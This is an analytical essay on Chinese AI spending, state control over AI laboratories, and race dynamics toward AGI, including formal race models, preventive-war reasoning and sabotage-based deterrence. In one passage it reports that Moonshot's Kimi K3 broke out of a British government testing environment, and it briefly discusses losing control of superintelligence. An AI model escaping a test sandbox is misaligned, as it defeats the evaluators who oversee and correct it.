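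China can have idle data centres and a compute shortage at once because much of the spare capacity is the wrong kind. Some local companies bought chips too weak for current large models, and many older buildings can't house AI servers. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also blames incompatible software. An executive quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* pointed out that places with cheap power lack customers, who are in places short of power. A government can therefore spend a lot on computing without helping a frontier laboratory much.

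Debt may not stop China from spending on AI. Shih estimated local government debt at 120–140% of GDP and said some of these governments had left teachers and civil servants unpaid for months. He still expected AI to receive funding, because the banks put Xi's priorities first.

### How Chinese spending compares with American spending

In July the NDRC cited estimates that China would invest 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) in its computing network between 2026 and 2030, or about $120 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about six times that annual amount, or about $725 billion, on capital projects in 2026 alone, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results.

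The two figures don't cover the same things. The American one includes warehouses and data centres abroad, while the Chinese one may leave out some company spending on AI. Building also costs less in China. But a gap this large would probably remain after any reasonable adjustment. Chinese companies would surely spend more if they could buy all the advanced chips they wanted, so the gap doesn't show that Chinese leaders care less about AI.

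### Does political control pay for innovation?

Police forces also buy AI, and their purchases are the most rigorously studied part of Chinese AI spending. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether unrest leads local governments to buy facial-recognition AI, and whether winning these contracts makes companies more innovative.

The researchers collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020, nearly 3 million government contracts, and the software registrations of 7,837 facial-recognition companies. They then tested whether a prefecture, the level of government below a province, bought more AI for its police and other security agencies in the quarter after unusual unrest. The test accounted for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes.

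When unrest was one standard deviation higher, purchases in the next quarter were about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Judging by the paper's summary statistics, this means that roughly 18 more incidents of unrest were followed by about 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as rapid growth, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, such as thunder and rain, to help predict whether a prefecture would have unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest predicted this way had a larger effect on purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The method fails if the weather affects purchases in some other way, such as by hurting the local economy, but controlling for local income and government revenue made little difference.

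The technology also seemed to work. Weather that usually led to unrest had less effect where security agencies had already bought more AI.

For the second question, they looked at companies that won their first security contract in an area with above-median unrest. Two years later these companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, including products for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is access to government data. A police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people, and a company can use what it learns from such data in other products.

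The study counts new software, most of which was a modest improvement on existing products. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that repression is the main reason for China's success in AI. Their data end before ChatGPT, so they don't show whether the finding holds for frontier models. Police have the millions of images of faces that a facial-recognition company needs. But a laboratory training a large language model mostly needs text and enormous amounts of compute, and a police contract supplies little of either.

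Political control could hold chatbots back. Shih expects the party to insist that people check what AI systems produce, no matter how well developers train the systems to avoid forbidden subjects. Patel was less sure, because Chinese companies had already built successful social media apps under heavy censorship.

### Can authoritarian countries innovate?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "king's dilemma", in which a ruler who keeps tight control stifles innovation and one who relaxes it risks losing power. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) argues that China escaped the dilemma. Its leaders kept firm political control but invested in education, let scientists join international research networks, and tolerated a large private sector under party supervision. In 2025 China entered the top ten of the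 Global Innovation Index.

Chinese laboratories are only months behind the best in the world, so the strong form of the older view is clearly wrong. But a weaker form fits the evidence on spending fairly well. According to Shih, most of the waste was in projects that officials chose, and many of the best companies started with private money. If the party's skill lies in knowing when to leave people alone, smart authoritarianism would also predict this pattern.

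Nobody can say in advance how much control is too much. The party's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 looked like a return to the king's dilemma, but the AI boom that followed suggested that the party had escaped it. In November 2026 the authorities announced an investigation of Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary, whom many people saw as a supporter of technology companies. The next day shares in the chip designer Biren fell 24.7% in Hong Kong, during a wider fall in Asian AI stocks. The announcement didn't mention any companies, but investors evidently thought that losing a political patron could matter.

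### What an all-out effort would require

A race for AGI would mean giving one laboratory resources that many laboratories now share. Patel asked Shih what it would take to give DeepSeek every Huawei AI chip, along with the land and energy to use them. Shih thought the cyberspace commission might lead this effort but would have to share power with whoever controlled the physical investment, such as Premier Li Qiang or He Lifeng. The rest of the table is based on the agencies' ordinary duties.

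| Resource | Who would have to act | Who would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | MIIT and Huawei | Alibaba, ByteDance, other laboratories and cloud customers |
| Power | NDRC and the state grid companies | Factories and other data centres nearby |
| Land | A provincial or city government | Provinces that wanted the project themselves |
| Money | State banks and He Lifeng | Other industries and local projects |

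Land would be the easiest to find, because a local party secretary can overrule most regulators in his area. Power would be harder to find. Experts quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* describe growing pressure on the grid, although data centres used only 1.68% of China's electricity, according to The Strategist.

The worst fight would be over chips, and there still might not be enough of them. 80,000 Hours estimates that a laboratory with every domestic chip would have about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2027. That would be roughly 2% of the United States' total if the American lead hadn't changed. The government could add American chips from data centres inside China, but it couldn't simply seize those that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia.

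Only Xi could settle this. Ministries and provinces can't give each other orders, and the companies that lost their chips would appeal to every official who depended on them for jobs or taxes. A minister who forced the plan through would also take the blame if the laboratory failed. Shih thought Xi could create a new body for the project or put Ding Xuexiang in charge. When Shih spoke in 2025, the government was still building data centres through its existing agencies.

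Xi would also have to be confident that he had picked the right laboratory. DeepSeek succeeded although nobody in Beijing had chosen it, and a programme that denied chips to other laboratories would make another unexpected success less likely. It would also raise the question of who controlled the chosen laboratory.

### The Gulf monarchies and Russia

In the Gulf, a few members of a ruling family can commit billions of dollars to AI with little bargaining. Saudi Arabia's Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund and Humain, the AI company the fund launched in 2025. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI.

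Gulf rulers can move quickly, but they depend on American permission to buy advanced chips and on foreign customers to use them. Shih pointed out that Gulf data centres would need customers able to spend billions of dollars, and suggested that China could supply them. Selling to Chinese laboratories could endanger the supply of American chips, so the ruling families can't choose their customers on price alone.

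Putin has far fewer options. He said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a stronger statement than anything in Xi's published remarks. But the war in Ukraine competes for the money, sanctions block legal purchases of the best chips, and many of Russia's technology workers left after the invasion. These limits constrain the country's main developers, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex. Putin could order a national AGI project, but he couldn't supply it with enough chips to compete. Adapting open-weight models from China would cost much less.

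## Would an authoritarian government take over its AI laboratories?

A government that gave one laboratory most of the country's chips would want a say in how the laboratory used them, but it wouldn't have to own the laboratory to have that say. There are at least nine steps between independence and nationalisation, and the Chinese government has taken most of them with one AI company or another.

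| Step | What it lets the government do | Chinese example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Learn what companies are building | Companies register their algorithms |
| Licensing | Keep a product off the market | Public chatbots need clearance from the internet regulator |
| Control of releases | Decide who can have a model | Draft export controls, October 2026 |
| Party or state representatives | Put its own people inside a company | A state-appointed director at a ByteDance subsidiary |
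| Minority stakes | Vote as a shareholder | State AI fund's stake in DeepSeek |
| Travel limits | Keep key people in the country | Some Alibaba and DeepSeek staff need approval to go abroad |
| Compute allocation | Choose which laboratories get chips | Only in part: pressure to use Chinese chips |
| Mandatory access | Inspect or use unreleased models | Legal powers, but no known case |
| Direct orders | Overrule a company's managers | Order to undo Meta's purchase of Manus |
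| Nationalisation | Own or run the laboratory | None |

The steps don't have to come in this order, and a travel ban can affect a laboratory more than a small shareholding does.

### What the Chinese government already controls

In 2021 a company backed by the internet regulator, the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. People call such holdings golden shares because they carry more power than their size suggests. The party also expects any company with three or more party members to have a party organisation. Outsiders know little about whether these party organisations influence technical decisions at AI laboratories.

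The state's stake in DeepSeek is small but unusual. When the company first took outside money in June 2026, investors had to go through a partnership run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and got no votes. Only the state's AI investment fund invested directly and kept its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The fund put in about 980 million yuan (郑, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, 2026). At a valuation of more than $50 billion, that would buy at most 0.3% of the company.

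State-backed investors supplied 27% of the second round that autumn, up from 2% of the first, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek第二輪千億融資細節曝光！騰訊寧王領跑 吸引30家投資人入場*, which cites The Information. All the investors in the second round together hold about 17% of DeepSeek, so the state-backed ones hold just under 5%, again without votes. Some of the state-backed investors, such as China Mobile, may simply want a profit. But DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares on the Shanghai exchange, and regulators can stop a share sale, as they did with Ant. That power probably gives the government more influence over Liang than its votes do.

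Controls on people have tightened faster. Some engineers already had to report their travel plans, but by May 2026 the authorities required certain founders, researchers and executives to get approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Business Standard's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reports that in September officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. Rules that took effect that month also allow exit bans over possible threats to the country's technological security. Both articles rely on anonymous sources for the approval requirement, and nobody has published a list of the people it covers.

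The Chinese government has influenced which chips laboratories use more than how many each one gets. Officials have discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200. They also urged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei chips, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. DeepSeek kept running into technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model came out late. There is no known case of the government taking chips from one laboratory to give to another.

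Chinese law would allow the government to demand access to an unreleased model. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to help the intelligence services, and the 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. The government may not have needed to demand access, because the army can download open-weight models without asking the laboratories. The government would have more reason to do so if laboratories kept their best models private.

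The clearest direct order concerned Manus, a company that made AI agents and had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion in December 2025. The following April the planning ministry, the NDRC, ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and the authorities reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation.

The Chinese state has not taken over an AI laboratory, but it has taken over other private companies. In 2018 the insurance regulator took control of Anbang, a large insurer whose founder was on trial for fraud, and a new state-owned insurer later absorbed the business. Officials could say they were protecting policyholders. They would find it harder to justify seizing a successful laboratory, but China has no independent court that could stop them.

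### Limits on open-weight models

In mid-2026 China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). One source said officials had talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences. In May, legal experts had proposed a tiered system in which developers could release basic tools after a simple filing but might have to keep the most sensitive models inside China or unpublished.

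The draft export controls that the government published on 16 October were milder. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a licence to export a model's weights, or the private technology behind it, if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations. The largest Chinese models so far have used about a fifth of that.
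- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models already do.
- It ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures, including how much people use it.

A weak but popular model could therefore need a licence. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), foreign customers could still use a restricted model through its developer's own service, and the commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

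It is less clear whether posting new weights online would count as exporting them. Before the rules were final, the government began requiring companies to register technology exports. Its form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-weight releases. Because technology that is already public is exempt, a company with a large model nearly ready has good reason to publish it before the rules take effect.

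DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration and the procedures for open release within a week, according to a state media account quoted in *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (The Business Times, 2026). By mid-November, however, Alibaba had released its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had cut their models' ability to carry out cyber-attacks, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The draft rules may not explain Alibaba's decision, because it had kept some of its best models closed before and a closed model is easier to charge for.

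*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) pointed out in August that Xi's Shanghai speech had called for both openness and control, and argued that the government had not settled on a balance between them. That still seems right. The government is building a system that could stop an open-weight release, but there is no public case of it stopping one.

### Why steering may be enough

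In July 2026, The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argued that Beijing has less need to own its laboratories because it has so many other ways to control companies. The government can set technical standards, decide what state companies buy, build the data centres that laboratories depend on, and tell managers privately what it wants. American commentators often assume that Beijing could nationalise its laboratories overnight, which the article considered partly true but misleading for this reason.

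Seizing a laboratory could also damage it. The best Chinese laboratories depend on engineers who could work elsewhere, on contact with foreign researchers, and on the freedom to try an idea without asking an official. A nationalised laboratory might lose its best people and slow down as its managers spent more time reporting to ministries. It could then fall behind even with privileged access to chips. Political interference did similar damage in the nuclear programmes that Hymans studied.

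Steering has some of the same costs. The travel limits may persuade ambitious engineers to leave China early in their careers, before they become important enough for the government to stop them. The Cairo Review's essay recognises this danger and calls gradual over-steering China's main risk. A leader might not notice the damage, because reports don't include researchers who never joined a laboratory.

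The essay lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider harsher measures:

- One laboratory becomes indispensable to the state and resists its guidance.
- A model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- War or an acute crisis breaks out, for example over Taiwan, or sanctions threaten the supply of compute.
- An American or allied laboratory crosses a dangerous threshold while China depends on private companies whose interests differ from the state's.
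- Laboratories come to rely on foreign data centres or investors in ways that Beijing finds unacceptable.

Even then, according to the essay, the government would probably start with tighter licences, mandatory access and control over compute, and would seize a laboratory only if these failed.

Milder versions of some of these conditions have already occurred. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government testing environment. Chinese officials were also deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, against China. The Chinese government responded with meetings, draft rules and new safety standards, as the essay would predict. But the essay doesn't specify how serious an incident must be to trigger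 a seizure, so these cases are little help in judging whether its five conditions are the right ones.

A US rule may also soon reduce Chinese laboratories' dependence on foreign data centres. Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on chips abroad, according to Paul Triolo, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires some of the operators who rent out those chips to get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A person familiar with Moonshot said losing all its foreign compute could stretch the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. The company would then need more chips inside China, where the government has far more say over who gets them. American restrictions could therefore give Beijing more control over its laboratories without any new Chinese law.

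In Russia and the Gulf, the state or the ruling family already controls much of the AI industry. Even Yandex, a private company, gave a new foundation a golden share in 2019 that let it veto large share purchases, and in 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors. Putin therefore has little need to nationalise AI companies.

### The forced merger in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes a much more drastic takeover. It is fiction based on forecasts. In it, China falls behind because it lacks chips, and its leader nationalises AI research in mid-2026. The country's best researchers share their work in a collective led by DeepCent, the fictional leading company. The government builds the collective a huge data centre beside a nuclear power station, with secure housing for the researchers. The collective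 soon has almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to the site.

By December 2026 nothing like this had happened. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu were still competing, and Liang had just raised billions of dollars while keeping control of his company. The predicted date was wrong, but the reasoning may still be right. A country with few chips might well do better by putting them in one place.

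Suppose five equal laboratories merge into one with five times the chips. If progress grows with the square root of compute, an assumption invented for this example, the merged laboratory would advance 2.2 times as fast as each did before, provided its researchers worked just as well. It would still be faster unless the merger cut the researchers' output by more than 55%. If progress grows only with the cube root of compute, that limit falls to about 42%. So a leader who wanted one very strong laboratory might accept heavy losses of talent.

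This argument supports pooling chips, which the government could do without owning the laboratories. It could direct the chips to one private laboratory and leave the founder in charge. If it nationalised the five laboratories but kept them separate, it would lose talent without gaining the extra chips. In practice, a merger would also leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### What the technology crackdown suggests

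China's crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022 is probably the best recent evidence of how the party treats a private industry it has come to distrust. In *High Wire* (2024), the legal scholar Angela Zhang uses it to explain why Chinese regulation swings between extremes. Regulators follow the top leaders' signals. While the leaders favour an industry, no agency wants to be the one that holds it back, so problems build up. Once the leaders turn against it, agencies compete to prove their loyalty and extend their powers, and nobody considers the combined effect. The leaders eventually see the damage and stop the crackdown.

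The events fit this pattern well. In 2016 Didi took over Uber's Chinese business without the approval of the antitrust authorities, who opened an inquiry but never punished it. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, and ten days later they stopped Ant's share sale. Over the next year different agencies acted on monopolies, data security, video games and private tutoring, and a single directive destroyed most of the large tutoring industry. The government began to retreat in March 2022, when share prices were collapsing and Vice Premier Liu He promised measures to support the market.

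But Zhang developed her model partly to explain these events, so they are a weak test of it. Later AI policy is a better test, and the results are mixed. The CAC drafted its rules on generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's release and softened them before they took effect, so it neither waited long nor overreacted. Officials also consulted companies for months before publishing the draft export controls.

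The Manus affair fits Zhang's model better. The government seems to have done little when the company moved to Singapore. After Meta bought the company, the government reversed the deal, investigated other start-ups that had gone abroad and tightened the rules on foreign deals. The travel limits came at around the same time, though they may have had other causes. By December the government had not eased most of these measures, so the retreat that the model predicts had not yet happened.

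If the model applies to AI, a serious accident at a Chinese laboratory would lead several agencies to impose harsh measures at once, some of which they would later relax. Those measures might not include a takeover, since Alibaba, Ant and Didi stayed in private hands even at the height of the crackdown. A seizure would also be harder to reverse than a fine, because researchers who left the laboratory might never come back.

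### Is Washington moving in the same direction?

The US government has also gained more control over its laboratories, though it started with much less. In early 2026 Anthropic, whose models the government was already using on classified systems, refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The Cairo Review's essay describes this as a dispute over who decides how the state may use AI, and argues that such disputes make nationalisation more plausible. Yet by June the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

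An executive order in June invited laboratories to give the government access to new models for 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rejects any licensing system. The same month, the government barred foreigners from accessing Mythos or Fable 5, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had built for the public. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Officials believed there was a way around Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic thought the problem was limited and didn't justify such broad restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards.

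An American government order led to the worldwide shutdown of a leading model, and nobody has reported a Chinese order with a comparable effect. According to the essay, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvised the decision, and nobody knew who had the authority to make it. The government's next big step was much weaker. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force, according to the Associated Press.

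Mythos, a very capable model, seems to have pushed both governments towards more control, since it alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing within a few months. But it was not the only cause. China added algorithms to its list of restricted exports in 2020 because of a dispute over the sale of TikTok, and the Manus deal had nothing to do with Mythos. So far, both governments have mainly wanted to control who can use the best models. Neither has tried to run a laboratory, although Trump has shown interest in the government owning stakes in the leading ones.

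The two systems still differ in what a company can refuse. Anthropic turned down the Pentagon in public and stayed in business, but a Chinese founder who openly refused the army would risk losing his licence, his chips and his freedom to travel. Beijing can therefore get most of what it wants from a laboratory without taking it over. If an American laboratory won't cooperate, the government might have to give way or use emergency powers.

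Each government may also misread the other. Chinese analysts cite the Pentagon dispute and the Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency as evidence that Washington already treats American laboratories as part of the military. Many Americans regard Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. A Chinese leader who believed American laboratories worked for the Pentagon would have more reason to bring China's under direct control, even without a new American model.

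## What would they do if a rival seemed close to AGI?

A Chinese leader who thought American laboratories worked for the Pentagon would mind losing to them much more than one who saw them as ordinary companies. How much each side minds losing is a central variable in the best-known model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

### A model of the race

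In the model, teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as intended. If the system fails, the disaster is equally bad for everyone.

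A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and its system works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader has a lead of d and chooses a safety level of s. If the laggard accepts second place, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's system works, which is worth s(1 − e) on average. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − d. That becomes its chance of success, so overtaking is worth about s − d. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as

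s(1 − e) ≥ s − d, which simplifies to s ≤ d/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still lets it win, which is its lead divided by the enmity (d/e), or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman give the same result. With an enmity of 0.8, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of only 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. The laggard's payoff is then 0.05 whether it overtakes or not. A lead of 0.6 allows a safety level of 0.75 and cuts the chance of disaster to 25%.

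The model also has a surprising result about information. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. The model draws each team's capability at random from a range, and a wider range means skill matters more than cutting corners.

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, capability from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, capability from 0 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
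| Only their own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. In the first example, they are least safe when they know every team's capability, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. It is safer for each team to know only its own capability, because then a team takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. In the second example, where enmity is lower and skipping precautions helps a team more, teams are least safe when each knows only its own capability.

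### Luck and uncertainty

In this model the fastest team always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They use "decisiveness" to mean how much a small performance advantage improves a state's chance of winning. In their formula, an advantage of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1 and 88% if it is 10.

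They find that races are usually more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because cutting corners then brings a bigger advantage. Knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger only in very decisive races. In less decisive ones, it reduces the danger, because a state that learns it is far behind may stop competing.

The race to build long-range missiles illustrates the danger of not knowing how far a rival has got. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. But Emery-Xu and his co-authors chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test whether the model is right.

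Nobody knows how decisive a race for AGI would be. If recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few months into a much larger one, the race would be very decisive. If companies and armies took years to make good use of AGI, being first would matter less.

### The options of a government that is behind

In these models a laggard can only go faster or accept second place, but a real government has more choices.

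Speeding up is the obvious response, especially when the gap looks small enough to close. The United States launched its first satellite only four months after Sputnik. China would find it harder to catch up in AI, because it can't quickly make more advanced chips. Xi could concentrate China's existing chips in one laboratory. He could also let laboratories skip safety tests, though nobody knows how much time that would save. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that faster progress gives researchers less time to work on safety at each level of capability, so systems are less safe when they reach the next one.

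The rivals' hostility may matter more than the gap between them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding by Stafford and others that a larger gap makes the race more dangerous when hostility is high. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives the opposite result, so a big American lead would not necessarily make a race with China safer.

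Copying and stealing are cheaper than catching up through research. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that Soviet spies probably brought forward the first Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A spy who stole an AI model's parameters would have a working system rather than a design, although China would still need chips to run it and would have to steal the next model too. Chinese laboratories may already be closing much of the gap through distillation, which is less likely than theft to cause a crisis.

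Theft could also make the leader more reckless. In the two-team example, if the laggard stole enough to cut the lead from 0.6 to 0.2, the leader would reduce its safety from 0.75 to 0.25. But Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the laggard would have more reason to attack if the leader made theft impossible.

Sabotage is most attractive when a short delay could make a big difference. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) list chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers as possible targets for a state trying to hold back a rival's AI, and note that Iran has already attacked data centres with drones. A cyber-attack would be cheaper and easier to deny. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller of RAND warns that if an attack costs almost nothing, a state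 may try it even with a tiny chance of success. But the United States has several frontier laboratories, so stopping one might only put another in the lead.

A lagging government could also negotiate. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the pact works only if the gap between them is within certain limits. China would have reason to want a slowdown while it was behind, so the Americans would be suspicious of its offer. China and the United States have begun to talk about AI incidents, but those talks don't cover a pact of this kind.

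The last option is to let the rival get there first and adopt the technology later. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might do this if they expected to put AGI to better use than the Americans. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. Waiting fits China's emphasis on spreading AI through the economy, and it requires the least commitment from a leader who is curious about AGI but not convinced that it will be decisive. It would be a serious mistake if the rival's systems improved themselves so quickly that nobody could catch up.

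A government that waits can still protect itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. China could do the same. Russia reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons when, worried about American missile defences, it developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that those defences can't intercept.

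### Why a weaker state might attack first

Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who explained in 1995 how a commitment problem can lead to war when power is about to shift, even if both sides would prefer a deal.

Suppose the leader and the laggard in the race to AGI disagree over something worth 100 to each of them. If they fought today, the laggard would have a 40% chance of winning, and each side would suffer losses worth 10. War is therefore worth 30 to the laggard and 50 to the leader. Both would be better off if they agreed to give the laggard 35 and the leader 65.

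Now suppose the leader is about to build AGI, which would cut the laggard's chance of winning a war to 10%. War would then be worth nothing to the laggard, so the leader could break the agreement and offer the laggard almost nothing. The leader may sincerely promise not to, but nobody can enforce the promise, so the laggard would rather fight now, while war is still worth 30.

The result depends on how likely the laggard thinks the leader's project is to work. If it thinks the chance is 10%, waiting is worth 0.9 × 35, or 31.5, which is slightly better than fighting. At 20%, waiting is worth only 28, so it attacks. Burdette and Demelash study this danger in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to the newsletter Import AI, they find that AI could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. Persuading Chinese leaders that AGI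 is close and decisive could therefore make them more dangerous as well as more careful.

A state considering a preventive attack also needs a clear idea of how soon its rival will reach AGI. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Bas and Coe's study of nuclear programmes, which found that a state's estimate of how soon its rival would finish predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. Intelligence officers can look for enriched uranium, but they have no similar measure of how many months a laboratory is from AGI.

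The damage from a war between nuclear powers would also be far greater than 10. If it were 50 for each side, fighting today would be worth minus 10 to the laggard, and it would do better to give in later. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that AGI wouldn't remove the protection that nuclear weapons provide. To disarm China, the United States would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, in an operation it could never fully test. China could respond with decoys, or even smuggle weapons into American cities. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous.

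If Fearon is right, Chinese leaders could lose the race to AGI and still be safe from conquest. But they might not believe this, and Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders think AGI can do. Fearon expects that if AGI seemed to threaten a country's nuclear forces, its government would build more weapons or change how it deployed them, which has dangers of its own.

### Could threats of sabotage keep the peace?

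*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to deter states from trying to dominate others through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyber-attacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. Every government would expect this, so none would try. The paper calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

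The proposal has some appeal for a government that is behind. China would only need to be able to damage American laboratories, not match them. The proposal would also give each side a reason to let the other see what it was doing, since a government that feared the worst might attack.

A RAND researcher raises several objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack.

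The lack of a threshold seems the most serious problem. In a nuclear crisis both sides know what a launch looks like, but an AI laboratory might pass the critical point during an ordinary training run. Chinese leaders could attack too early because of a false alarm, or wait too long for better evidence. The objection about hundreds of targets applies less to cyber-attacks, which might need to reach only a few large training sites. Even a cyber-attack would have to come before the laboratory copied the finished model.

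China could also threaten Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A blockade would cut off new supplies, but American laboratories could keep using the chips they already had, so it would be a poor way to stop a project months from success. It could also start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

Some people in the United States have also considered force, and one analyst has argued that the US government should consider striking Chinese data centres if China came close to AGI first. A Chinese leader might therefore fear an attack whether China was behind or ahead.

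### Does racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Advocates assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both are true, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system powerful enough to defeat the great powers would also be disastrous if its developers lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government.

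On this view the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in nine chance that its rival will too. An agreement could therefore work without perfect inspections.

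That result depends heavily on how much a state values winning alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, the state would hold back only if it were at least 50% confident that its rival would too. If it were more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do. A leader who thought his engineers could control superintelligence might well value winning alone that highly.

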